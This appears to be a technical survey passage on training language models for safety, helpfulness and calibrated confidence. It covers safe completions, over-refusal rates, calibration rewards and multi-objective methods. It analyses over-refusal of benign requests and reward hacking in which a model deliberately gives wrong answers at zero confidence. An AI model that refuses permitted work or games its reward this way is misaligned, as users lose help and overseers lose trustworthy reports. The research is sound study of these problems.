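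People who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions. For 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, three to five reviewers compared each pair of responses.

| Human reviewers' judgments | Trained to refuse | Trained for safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: responses rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: more helpful response | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: responses rated safe | 85% | 90% |
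| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: more helpful response | 32% | 56% |

On 620 prompts related to biological risks, GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were also less serious than o3's. Of these responses, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was as safe on these prompts as the refusing one and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

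The controlled pair improved on helpfulness without becoming less safe overall, so part of the old conflict came from how developers had trained models to refuse. But safe completions don't remove the conflict when the useful detail is also the dangerous one. GPT-5 refused to give the firework user any figures and pointed them to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets. o3's answer would have been more useful to both a licensed professional and someone planning an attack.

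*ALTSTEER* (2026) extends the idea beyond training. Its method keeps the model's decision to refuse but steers the refusal towards an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Over-refusal in recent models

Recent Claude models rarely refuse harmless requests in Anthropic's own tests. According to *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's 2025 system card, Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests on sensitive topics, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5 also handled 99.78% of clearly harmful requests properly. A test with so few failures can hardly show whether a newer model is safer, so a small rise in over-refusal is easier to detect than any safety benefit that came with it.

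The results from 2026 do not all point the same way:

- Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from June 2026, reports very low over-refusal and about the same performance as earlier models on bias. Responses to users who talked about suicide and self-harm got worse in some respects.
- Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, with high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests. Its results on bias were comparable to those of Opus 4.8.
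- Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 again reports little over-refusal, but the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

Opus 5's results suggest that a model can do well on both kinds of request, while Mythos 5.1 seems to do slightly better on one kind at the expense of the other. Neither result is much evidence about RLHF in particular, since the models differ in more than their rewards.

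Anthropic dealt with many of the problems in Mythos 5, and reduced those in Mythos 5.1, by adding safety instructions to the system prompt on claude.ai. InstructGPT, too, was less toxic than GPT-3 only when instructed to be respectful. Developers can change such instructions quickly without retraining the model, but the instructions protect users only in products that include them, so companies that build their own products on these models have to write their own.

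## Rewarding honest confidence during training

Biased raters make models overconfident, but so does training in which a program checks answers and rewards only the correct ones. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics problems, using GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt. During training, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and varied less from one answer to the next.

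Whether this made calibration worse depends on the measure. The ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy over five mathematics tests rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. Ma and colleagues emphasise a different figure, which covers only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy and rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Both values are higher than the corresponding ECE, which is impossible under the published formula, so the researchers probably averaged over the overconfident answers alone.

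Rising confidence is easier to detect on tasks where training doesn't improve accuracy, because higher accuracy can't mask it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for correct answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, but the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. An error of 0.46 at 54% accuracy means the model stated close to 100% confidence almost every time. In MIT's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, Damani explains that a model learns to guess when it earns nothing for expressing uncertainty.

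### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

Damani and colleagues' remedy, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), includes the Brier score in the reward. The agent gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $z=1$ for a right answer and $z=0$ for a wrong one, it earns

$$R=z-(q-z)^2.$$

An answer given with 90% confidence receives a reward of 0.99 if it is right and -0.81 if it is wrong. At 10% confidence, the rewards are 0.19 and -0.01.

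If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The second term disappears when $q=p$, so the agent does best to report its true chance of being right, which earns it $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the agent also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. Suppose it can give an answer with a 70% chance of being right or one with a 30% chance. If it reports its confidence honestly, it earns 0.49 for the first and 0.09 for the second. If it claimed 100% confidence in the first, it would earn only 0.40.

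### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

The correctness term is essential because, without it, an agent can get the highest possible reward by giving useless answers with perfect calibration. The reward would then be $-(q-z)^2$, and an honest agent with a 70% chance of being right would expect $-0.7\times0.3=-0.21$. If it instead gave an answer it knew to be wrong and stated 0% confidence, it would score 0, the maximum.

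*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) works out which rewards avoid this problem. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer at confidence $q$ and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one, and suppose that honest reports are optimal. If the agent's chance of being right rises slightly above $p$, its expected reward changes at the rate $f(p)-g(p)$. The agent therefore always gains from giving an answer that is more likely to be right if, at every confidence, a right answer earns more than a wrong one. When honest reports are optimal, this difference never shrinks as confidence grows, so a developer only has to check that it is positive near zero confidence.

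Under RLCR, the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong answer at the same confidence $q$ is $2q$, which is never negative. If the developer multiplies the Brier term by a weight $k$, the difference becomes $1-k+2kq$, so the reward is safe, meaning a right answer never gets less than a wrong one, only for weights up to 1. Replacing the Brier term with log loss is unsafe at any weight, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. The table shows when an agent would gain by giving up, which means deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

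| Reward for a right answer | Reward for a wrong answer | Giving up pays if the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|
| $-(1-q)^2$ | $-q^2$ | below 100% |
| $1+\log q$ | $\log(1-q)$ | below 65% |
| $1-2(1-q)^2$ | $-2q^2$ | below 50% |
| $1-(1-q)^2$ (RLCR) | $-q^2$ | never |

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with these rewards. When they used the Brier score or log loss without a correctness term, accuracy fell almost to zero on every dataset. The other unsafe rewards did most damage on hard questions, as the theory predicts. These are the results on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source paragraphs removed:

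| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with the Brier term doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier term reduced the model's correct answers by 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

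The theory predicts when giving up would earn more reward than trying, but not whether a model will learn to give up during training. On one set of mathematics problems, doubling the Brier term did no visible harm, while on another it reduced accuracy almost to zero even on the easiest problems. Log loss also did no visible harm at a weight of about 0.19, where giving up earns more reward only if the chance of being right is below about 1.3%.

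Averaged over many questions, RLCR's reward is accuracy minus the Brier score. It therefore creates the same incentives as the average score over all thresholds in Kalai and colleagues' exams, if declining at threshold $t$ earns $t$ points and an error earns 0. Tan and colleagues show that weighting the thresholds differently gives other safe rewards, some of which penalize confident errors more heavily. Under one such reward, a wrong answer at 99% confidence loses 3.6 points, compared with 0.98 under RLCR. The harsher rewards tended to make models less overconfident. But this 3.6-point reward also lowered accuracy on the easiest problems in one mathematics set to 33%, compared with 53% under the correctness-only reward, although in theory the harsher reward gives models no reason to answer wrongly.

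### RLCR on familiar and new tasks

Damani and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer it, so the model had to notice when information was missing. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its own uncertainty and then stated its confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six new tasks | ECE | AUROC |
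|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a separate model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. The model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved less. A model that always stated 62% confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.235 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. MIT announced that the method cut calibration error by up to 90%, which fits the HotpotQA result. On the new tasks, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21, less than half the correctness-only model's 0.46.

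The mathematics results were similar. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR nearly matched the correctness-only model's accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. On new tasks it lowered the ECE from 0.49 to 0.25, but accuracy was 1.6 points lower. A short round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR improved calibration further, but cut accuracy on the new tasks to 43.8%.

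Most of the benefit comes from the reward, not the written analysis of uncertainty. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. When they asked the correctness-only model to write one, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR still left the model overconfident on unfamiliar questions, where it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

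### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues ran RLCR on Qwen3-8B and found a larger loss of accuracy. RLCR averaged 56.5% over the five mathematics tests, compared with 60.4% for ordinary GRPO. Part of this difference comes from the prompt, since the GRPO model's accuracy fell to 57.4% when the researchers also asked it to state its confidence. Compared with GRPO under that prompt, RLCR did better on three tests and worse on two, the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a hard competition with only 30 problems a year.

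Ma and colleagues attribute the trade-off between accuracy and calibration to a conflict between gradients, the directions in which training changes a model's weights to improve each objective. Suppose a model is overconfident, and its more confident responses are more often right. Training for accuracy makes those responses more common, which raises the model's average confidence. Training to lower that average makes the same responses rarer and so reduces accuracy. They prove that the two gradients oppose each other under these conditions.

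The proof doesn't contradict the derivation of $p^2$, because the proof assumes that each response has a fixed confidence, so the model can become less confident only by writing different responses. An agent that states its confidence after its answer can also keep the answer and lower the stated confidence.

The proof also assumes fixed accuracy in the calibration gradient. Suppose half of a model's responses are right, and its confidence averages 95% for right responses and 85% for wrong ones. Its overall confidence is 90%, 40 points above its accuracy. If training raises accuracy to 60%, overall confidence rises to 91%, and the gap shrinks to 31 points. Better accuracy can therefore improve calibration even as confidence rises, as happened with the ECE in Ma and colleagues' own experiment.

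So the best possible policy is both accurate and calibrated, but training may have trouble reaching it. One difficulty is that the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers, $2q$, shrinks as the agent's stated confidence falls. The difference is 2 at 100% confidence and 0.2 at 10%, compared with 1 under a correctness-only reward. Once an agent has learned to state 10% confidence on hard problems, it therefore has less to gain from solving them. This could explain why RLCR lost accuracy only on AIME, although GRPO partly offsets the effect by rescaling rewards within each group of responses.

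Standard GRPO divides rewards by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which can cause overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect in a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result, which is a proper scoring rule. The ECE was 0.29 with standard GRPO, but below 0.04 with PPO or with GRPO without that division. Accuracy was about the same in all three cases.

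Suppose an effect occurs 80% of the time, and the model samples two predictions, 80% and 90%. The 90% prediction gets 0.12 more reward than the 80% prediction if the effect occurs and 0.69 less if it doesn't, so the honest 80% prediction gets more reward on average. But dividing by the standard deviation makes the two differences equal in size. The 90% prediction then does better on average, because it gets the higher reward four times out of five. GRPO therefore pushes the model towards 90%, and later beyond it.

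During reinforcement learning, a model also learns only from the confidence values it actually states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses before training. When the researchers applied RLCR to one of them, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve, because its stated confidence mostly moved between a few high values. Adding a round of supervised fine-tuning on examples that covered the whole range of confidence improved both calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones under five training methods, with similar accuracy.

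### Separate rewards and different weights

Ma and colleagues propose Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), which rewards the tokens of the reasoning and answer only for correctness and the tokens of the stated confidence only for calibration. A low stated confidence therefore can't weaken the reward for solving a hard problem.

DCPO compares a response's stated confidence with the average of the response's correctness (1 or 0) and the share of correct responses in its group. If six of eight responses are right, the target is 0.875 for the right ones and 0.375 for the wrong ones. Including the group's share makes the target less noisy than correctness alone.

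In Ma and colleagues' tests, DCPO reached an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, better than RLCR on both. When they combined the two rewards again, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE rose to 0.258.

However, DCPO penalises the absolute distance between the stated confidence and its target, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose six of the model's eight responses are right, but it can't tell which. Its honest confidence is 75%, but it minimises its expected penalty by stating 87.5%, the target for most of the responses. With a squared penalty, 75% would be the best report.

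An independent comparison was less favourable to DCPO's calibration. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B three times with each method and averaged the results over seven mathematics tests:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.204 | 0.775 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.171 | 0.831 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.198 | 0.848 |

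DCPO avoided RLCR's loss of accuracy, but its ECE was no better than that of ordinary GRPO, so a developer limited to these three methods would have to choose between accuracy and low calibration error. Fan and colleagues' own method, CREDO, did better on both, so the trade-off was avoidable. CREDO reads the confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens, which lets it train that number directly instead of relying on the model to sample a better one. In one run, it reached an accuracy of 75.3% and an ECE of 0.094.

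Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO) changes how much each response counts in training. GRPO weights all correct responses to a question equally, and all wrong ones equally, regardless of their probability under the model. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* that this amounts to increasing the average margin by which correct responses exceed wrong ones in log-probability per token. Training can increase that average by widening margins that were already large, while some wrong responses remain more probable than correct ones.

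CAPO instead weights each pair of a correct and a wrong response by

$$\sigma(-d/\tau),$$

where $d$ is the correct response's lead and $\tau$ is a setting, 0.5 for the larger of the two models tested. If the wrong response leads by 0.5, the pair has a weight of 0.73. If the correct one leads by 0.5, the weight is 0.27. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. CAPO also ignores correct responses that the reference model finds very improbable, since they may be lucky guesses, and wrong ones that it finds very probable, since they may contain mostly sound reasoning.

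On AIME 2025, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CAPO gave the correct response the higher probability in 79% of pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, compared with 54% after GRPO. Its accuracy was similar or better. CAPO improves only the ranking of responses, so it doesn't produce a number that a user could read as a 70% chance of being right. The researchers tested it only on mathematics.

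### Long answers with many claims

A short biography might contain 20 factual claims, some more reliable than others. If the whole text has a single confidence level, the reader can't tell which claims to check. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained models to split a long answer into separate claims and state a confidence level for each. An automatic checker then searched the web for evidence to decide whether each claim was correct.

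Liu and Wang first tried a single reward that combined correctness and the Brier score for every claim. About 95% of the stated confidences ended up above 0.9. One reason is that correct claims increasingly outnumbered wrong ones during training, so high confidence was usually right. Another is that GRPO compares whole answers, which contain different claims. An answer with better facts may score higher even if its confidences are worse, so the model learns little from the confidence part of the reward.

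The combined reward may also have had a design flaw. It gave each claim up to one point for calibration and subtracted a fixed penalty. If that penalty was 0.6, as in the main experiments, a false claim with 0% confidence would have earned 0.4 points, so the model could have raised its reward by adding such claims.

Their final method, CURE, trains calibration and correctness in separate stages. After preparatory training on the format, it uses DPO on pairs of answers that make the same claims with different confidences, so content doesn't affect which answer is preferred. It then uses GRPO to improve the claims, without changing the tokens that express confidence. A correct claim adds 0.4 points and a wrong one subtracts 0.6, so adding a claim raises the expected score only if it is more than 60% likely to be right.

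On FactBench, a set of requests for factual information, the best versions of the combined reward reached an accuracy of 83.9% and an AUROC of about 0.62, while CURE reached 84.4% and 0.67. On biographies, CURE raised the share of correct claims from 45.7% to 65.9%, but calibration worsened, with ECE rising from 0.124 to 0.189. The clearest gain was therefore in accuracy. The agent can still use its confidences to leave out claims below a chosen threshold, although a higher threshold also removes more true information.

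### Conversations without an answer key

All these methods need a way to decide whether an answer is correct, but much of the advice people ask for has no correct answer. Even for factual questions, the right response can be unclear. Tan and colleagues leave open whether an agent whose sources don't contain the answer should say so with 100% confidence or guess with very low confidence.

Developers could use raters' approval instead of an answer key, much as PPO-C uses the reward model's score. The algebra would still hold, but $p$ would be the chance that raters approve of the answer. An agent trained this way could learn to state high confidence in the wrong answer about cake pans because it correctly predicts that raters will approve of it.

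Researchers could also train on questions with known answers and hope that honest confidence carries over to the rest of the conversation. RLCR's results on new tasks are encouraging, but those tasks also had answer keys. Without an answer key, researchers can't easily measure whether honest confidence carried over.

Some conversations eventually produce a result that can be checked against the agent's prediction. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) trains agents on the gap between predicted and actual outcomes, and reports better performance and calibration on tasks that include a personal agent working over several turns. This suits an agent that books a table, since the booking either goes through or fails. If a user asks whether to leave their job, however, the outcome may not be clear for years. Their next message arrives much sooner, but it mostly shows whether they liked the advice.

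## Balancing several objectives in one training run

A dialogue agent has to be useful, safe and honest about its confidence, so developers need a way to decide which responses to favour when these goals conflict. They can combine the goals in the reward, the gradients or the finished weights, or leave part of the choice until the agent answers. With any of these methods, they must also decide how strongly to optimise.

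### Adding the rewards together

The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y).$$

The ideal policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\beta r}$, so $\beta w_i$ sets how strongly training optimises for goal $i$. Doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β.

Weights don't reliably set the balance between rewards unless the rewards have similar scales, so Sparrow's developers normalised each score before adding them. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robots, also normalises reward and cost separately. But normalising can exaggerate trivial differences once nearly every response is safe, because the safety scores then hardly vary and are divided by a tiny standard deviation.

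Scaling also doesn't settle how much helpfulness a gain in safety is worth. Developers can try several weights, but the result may jump from one extreme to the other. Suppose an agent can answer a request in three ways, and $w$ is the weight on helpfulness:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum at $w=0.4$ | Sum at $w=0.5$ | Sum at $w=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
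| B | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.675 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

C has the highest weighted sum when $w$ is below 0.5, and A has the highest when it is above. B never has the highest sum, although neither A nor C beats it on both measures. This is because an even mix of A and C averages 0.7 on each measure, which is better than B overall. The mix's weighted sum is the average of A's and C's, so at least one of them always scores higher than B.

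A reward that isn't a sum can select B. For example, OpenAI multiplied helpfulness by safety to train safe completions, and that product is 0.455 for B and 0.45 for each of the other two.

### Setting a limit on harm

Developers can instead maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. If every response must score at least 0.6 for safety, A is out, and B beats C because it is more helpful. Enforcing a limit on every possible response is difficult, however, so most methods limit the average:

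$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r]-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c]\le d.$$

Here $c$ is a cost that measures how harmful a response is, and $d$ is the limit. In the example, the cost is one minus the safety score and the limit is 0.4. An agent that uses A three quarters of the time and C one quarter has an average safety of 0.6, which just meets the limit, and an average helpfulness of 0.8, better than B's 0.7. But the limit applies only to the average, and three out of four of the agent's responses score only 0.5 for safety.

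The usual way to enforce the limit is a penalty whose weight, the Lagrange multiplier λ, changes during training. The policy maximises $r-\lambda(c-d)$, and after each step the algorithm updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(\text{average cost}-d)\},$$

where α sets the size of the change. The multiplier keeps rising while the policy breaks the limit and falls once the policy is safer than it needs to be.

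Without a KL penalty, the policy in the example always gives A at first, when $\lambda=0$. Each step raises λ by 0.1α until λ passes 1 and the policy switches to C. Giving C lowers λ by 0.3α per step, so the policy soon switches back to A. Over time it gives A three times as often as C, which is the mix calculated above, but a developer who stopped training at an arbitrary step would get a model that always gives one or the other. With the KL penalty, the policy settles on a mix of responses instead of alternating. If the reference model gives the three responses equally often and β is 10, λ settles near 0.68, and the policy gives A about 61% of the time, B 23% and C 17%.

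Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) made this approach prominent with *Safe RLHF*. They collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, so crowdworkers didn't have to weigh one against the other, and trained a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second. A single reward model might have worked less well, since Tanwar and Atanasova found that mixed training data weakened small reward models' judgments of harmlessness. Dai and colleagues alternated between updating the policy and the multiplier, $\lambda$, using a moving average of the cost model's scores to check whether the policy met the limit. They also divided the combined update by $1+\lambda$, so raising $\lambda$ shifted the balance towards safety without making the steps larger. At $\lambda=3$, helpfulness has a quarter of the weight and safety has three quarters. They reported fewer harmful responses and better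 performance after three rounds of fine-tuning.

Later methods address particular weaknesses:

- A policy can meet the limit in training by luck. Chittepu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train against a deliberately pessimistic limit and then test the model on held-out data. They release it only if the upper confidence bound on its cost is acceptable. If 4% of 500 test responses were unsafe, for example, the 95% upper bound would be about 5.4%, so the model would fail a 5% limit.
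- The multiplier may keep changing. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces it with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. In the A, B and C example, any fixed weight above 1 would hold the average at the limit, while a smaller one would leave the policy at A.
- One limit may not cover every kind of harm. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives each constraint its own multiplier and keeps ordinary weights for the remaining goals.
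- Retraining is expensive. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while it generates a response.

The fixed penalty still limits only the average. If it applied to each response's own shortfall instead, a weight above 2 would select B. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* rejects such limits on single responses because they would make training brittle by tying it to the worst violation.

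### Different goals for different requests

A developer may not want the same balance for every request. A user who asks for a cake recipe needs helpfulness, while someone who asks how to poison a cake should get a safe response. Rule-based rewards make the goals depend on the type of request. A grader, usually another language model, classifies the request as type $t$ and estimates how well the response meets each of several written rules. The reward is then

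$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{help}}(x,y)+\sum_j w_{t,j}\,\phi_j(x,y),$$

where $\phi_j$ is the grader's score for rule $j$ and $w_{t,j}$ is the rule's weight for that type. "Declines to give instructions" might have a weight of 2 for poisoning and −2 for baking. OpenAI's rubric for GPT-4 worked on the same principle, since it rewarded refusals only when the request was harmful.

Such rules avoid part of the trade-off, because the agent can give response A to harmless requests and response C to dangerous ones. But they depend on the grader classifying requests correctly. If it mistakes 5% of dangerous requests for harmless ones, training rewards the agent for answering that 5% in full. Some requests can't be classified from their text because a professional or an attacker could have written them, as with the firework question that OpenAI put to o3.

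### Correcting gradients that conflict

A training step on a weighted sum of objectives may also improve one objective while making another worse, even if a different step would improve both. This can happen because the step follows the weighted average of the objectives' gradients.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, look for that other step. Their method, RACO, trains directly on preference pairs and computes a separate DPO loss for each objective. If $g_i$ is the gradient of loss $i$ and $g_0=\sum_i w_i g_i$ is the weighted gradient, RACO moves the model against

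$$G=g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde g}{\|\tilde g\|},\qquad \tilde g=\sum_i\min(p_i,w_i)\,g_i.$$

The weights $p_i$ come from solving a small optimisation problem to find the direction with the best result for the worst-off objective, and $c$ limits the size of the correction.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradients of the two losses are (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1), and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A small descent step along the weighted gradient lowers the first loss at a rate of 0.70 but raises the second at a rate of 0.15. With $c=0.4$, the corrected step lowers both losses, the first at a rate of 0.57 and the second at a rate of 0.18.

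Taking the smaller of $p_i$ and $w_i$ stops the correction from favouring an objective the developer considers minor. If the correction weights were 0.3 and 0.7 and the developer's weights were 0.8 and 0.2, the smaller values would be 0.3 and 0.2, which would cut the second objective's share of the correction from 70% to 40%.

Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, aiming for both quality, as judged by people, and brevity. When one objective had more weight, two methods based on weighted losses generally improved it at the other's expense, while RACO improved both. People preferred the longer summary in 60% of the pairs. On these pairs, any gain in the measure of one objective causes an equal loss in the other, so RACO must have improved both by learning from the remaining pairs.

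They then trained Qwen and Gemma models of about 4 billion parameters on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5.1 preferred RACO's responses to those of rival methods in 53% to 77% of comparisons when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, and in 47% to 71% when the weights were equal. All these win rates are multiples of 1/166, which suggests only 166 comparisons each and a margin of error of about 8 points, so half of RACO's leads over rival methods at the 0.8 weight could be due to chance. The theory shows only that RACO ends at a point where the weighted loss can't easily fall further, which is also the goal of ordinary weighted training, though RACO may take a better path to it. Another gradient-based method, *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), also reports a better balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

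Gradients can help protect abilities that the model already has, too. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, compute reference gradients on small sets of general data, about 200 examples each for helpfulness and truthfulness. They then remove from each safety update the part that lies along those gradients:

$$\tilde g=g-U\,(U^{\top}g),$$

where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the reference gradients. For a small enough step, the projected update leaves the reference losses unchanged. It also discards any part of the safety update that would have improved them.

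The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples. These are Llama's results after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The last column shows a simpler remedy, averaging the trained model's weights with the original's:

| Test | Original | Safety training | With projection | With averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (safety) | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 | 83.3 |
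| WildChat (safety) | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 | 36.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 62.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 70.2 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.0 |

Projection recovered more than half of the loss in instruction following but gave up some of the gain in safety. It worked better on Qwen, scoring 97.1 on StrongReject against 95.5 for ordinary safety training, with almost no loss on IFEval. Projection added about an hour to a supervised run that normally took under two. Mixing in 10,000 general examples took longer and weakened the safety training.

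Sun and colleagues' summary score exaggerates the benefit for Llama. The score is the average relative change on ten tests, and it rises from 19.7% to 33.0% with projection. SimpleQA alone adds 15.8 points, more than the whole improvement, because a rise from 0.3% to 3.3% correct is large relative to the original 1.9%. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the separate tests.

The method protects only what the reference data cover. When Sun and colleagues used only helpfulness data as the reference for Qwen, its SimpleQA score barely recovered, and when they used only truthfulness data, instruction following got slightly worse. They included no reference data for calibration, so these results don't show whether projection would protect it.

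### Averaging the weights of trained models

Developers can also train models separately and combine them afterwards. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights of two models that started from the same base model, the merged model has weights

$$\theta=(1-a)\,\theta_1+a\,\theta_2.$$

One version averages models trained on different rewards, so a developer can change the balance by changing $a$ instead of training again. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, average a base model with its own tuned version to recover lost calibration. They suggest that this works because the two models lie in a connected region of weights with low loss, though they offer no formal proof. These are their results for Gemma 3 12B. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and higher ToxiGen scores are safer:

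| Share of tuned model ($a$) | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

The even mix is more accurate than either the base model or the tuned model, and has about half the tuned model's calibration error. This makes it Pareto-superior to the tuned model, as Hu and colleagues describe it, but only on accuracy and calibration. The mix loses much of the ability to follow instructions, and its ToxiGen score is no better than the base model's. Even at $a=0.9$, where instruction following is almost intact, the ToxiGen score is 28 points below the tuned model's. Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar drop, from 82.8 to 58.1.

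The researchers argue that merging adds no new risk because anyone can already download the base model, and that no merged model is less safe than its base. Their own figures for Qwen don't quite support the second claim, since most of its merges scored about two points below the base model on ToxiGen. But a developer choosing a model to deploy would compare the merge with the tuned model, and relative to the tuned model, merging improved calibration but greatly reduced safety.

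### Leaving the choice until the agent answers

A single policy trained on an average of conflicting rewards may fall short on all of them. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, give an example in which each response is represented by a number $y$ between 0 and 1. One reward, $1-y^2$, is highest at $y=0$, and the other, $1-(1-y)^2$, is highest at $y=1$. Training on their average produces a policy that always answers 0.5 and earns 0.75 on both rewards, below the maximum of 1.

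If the agent instead draws several responses and picks the best one for the reward that matters in the current conversation, varied responses help. The best policy for two draws spreads its responses evenly across the range from 0 to 1, and the selected response earns 0.83 on average. With more draws, the best policy concentrates more of its responses near 0 and 1. A policy that gave 0 half the time and 1 the other half would earn 0.94 on average with four draws, but only 0.5 with one.

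Takakura and colleagues therefore train the policy for the score it will achieve after best-of-N selection. They use GRPO but replace each response's reward with an estimate of how much the selected response would improve if the policy produced this one more often. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model for helpfulness and harmlessness with $N=4$. When the model also chose from four responses after training, it balanced the two goals better than a model trained on a weighted sum of the two rewards. With only one response, it did no better than the weighted-sum model.

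The method requires generating several responses for each answer, and someone has to decide which reward to use when choosing among them. This suits a harmless preference, such as for short or long answers, and Takakura and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Mistral model learned to write both. Safety is harder because, if users can pick the response they find most helpful, more varied responses give a malicious user more chances to obtain a harmful one.

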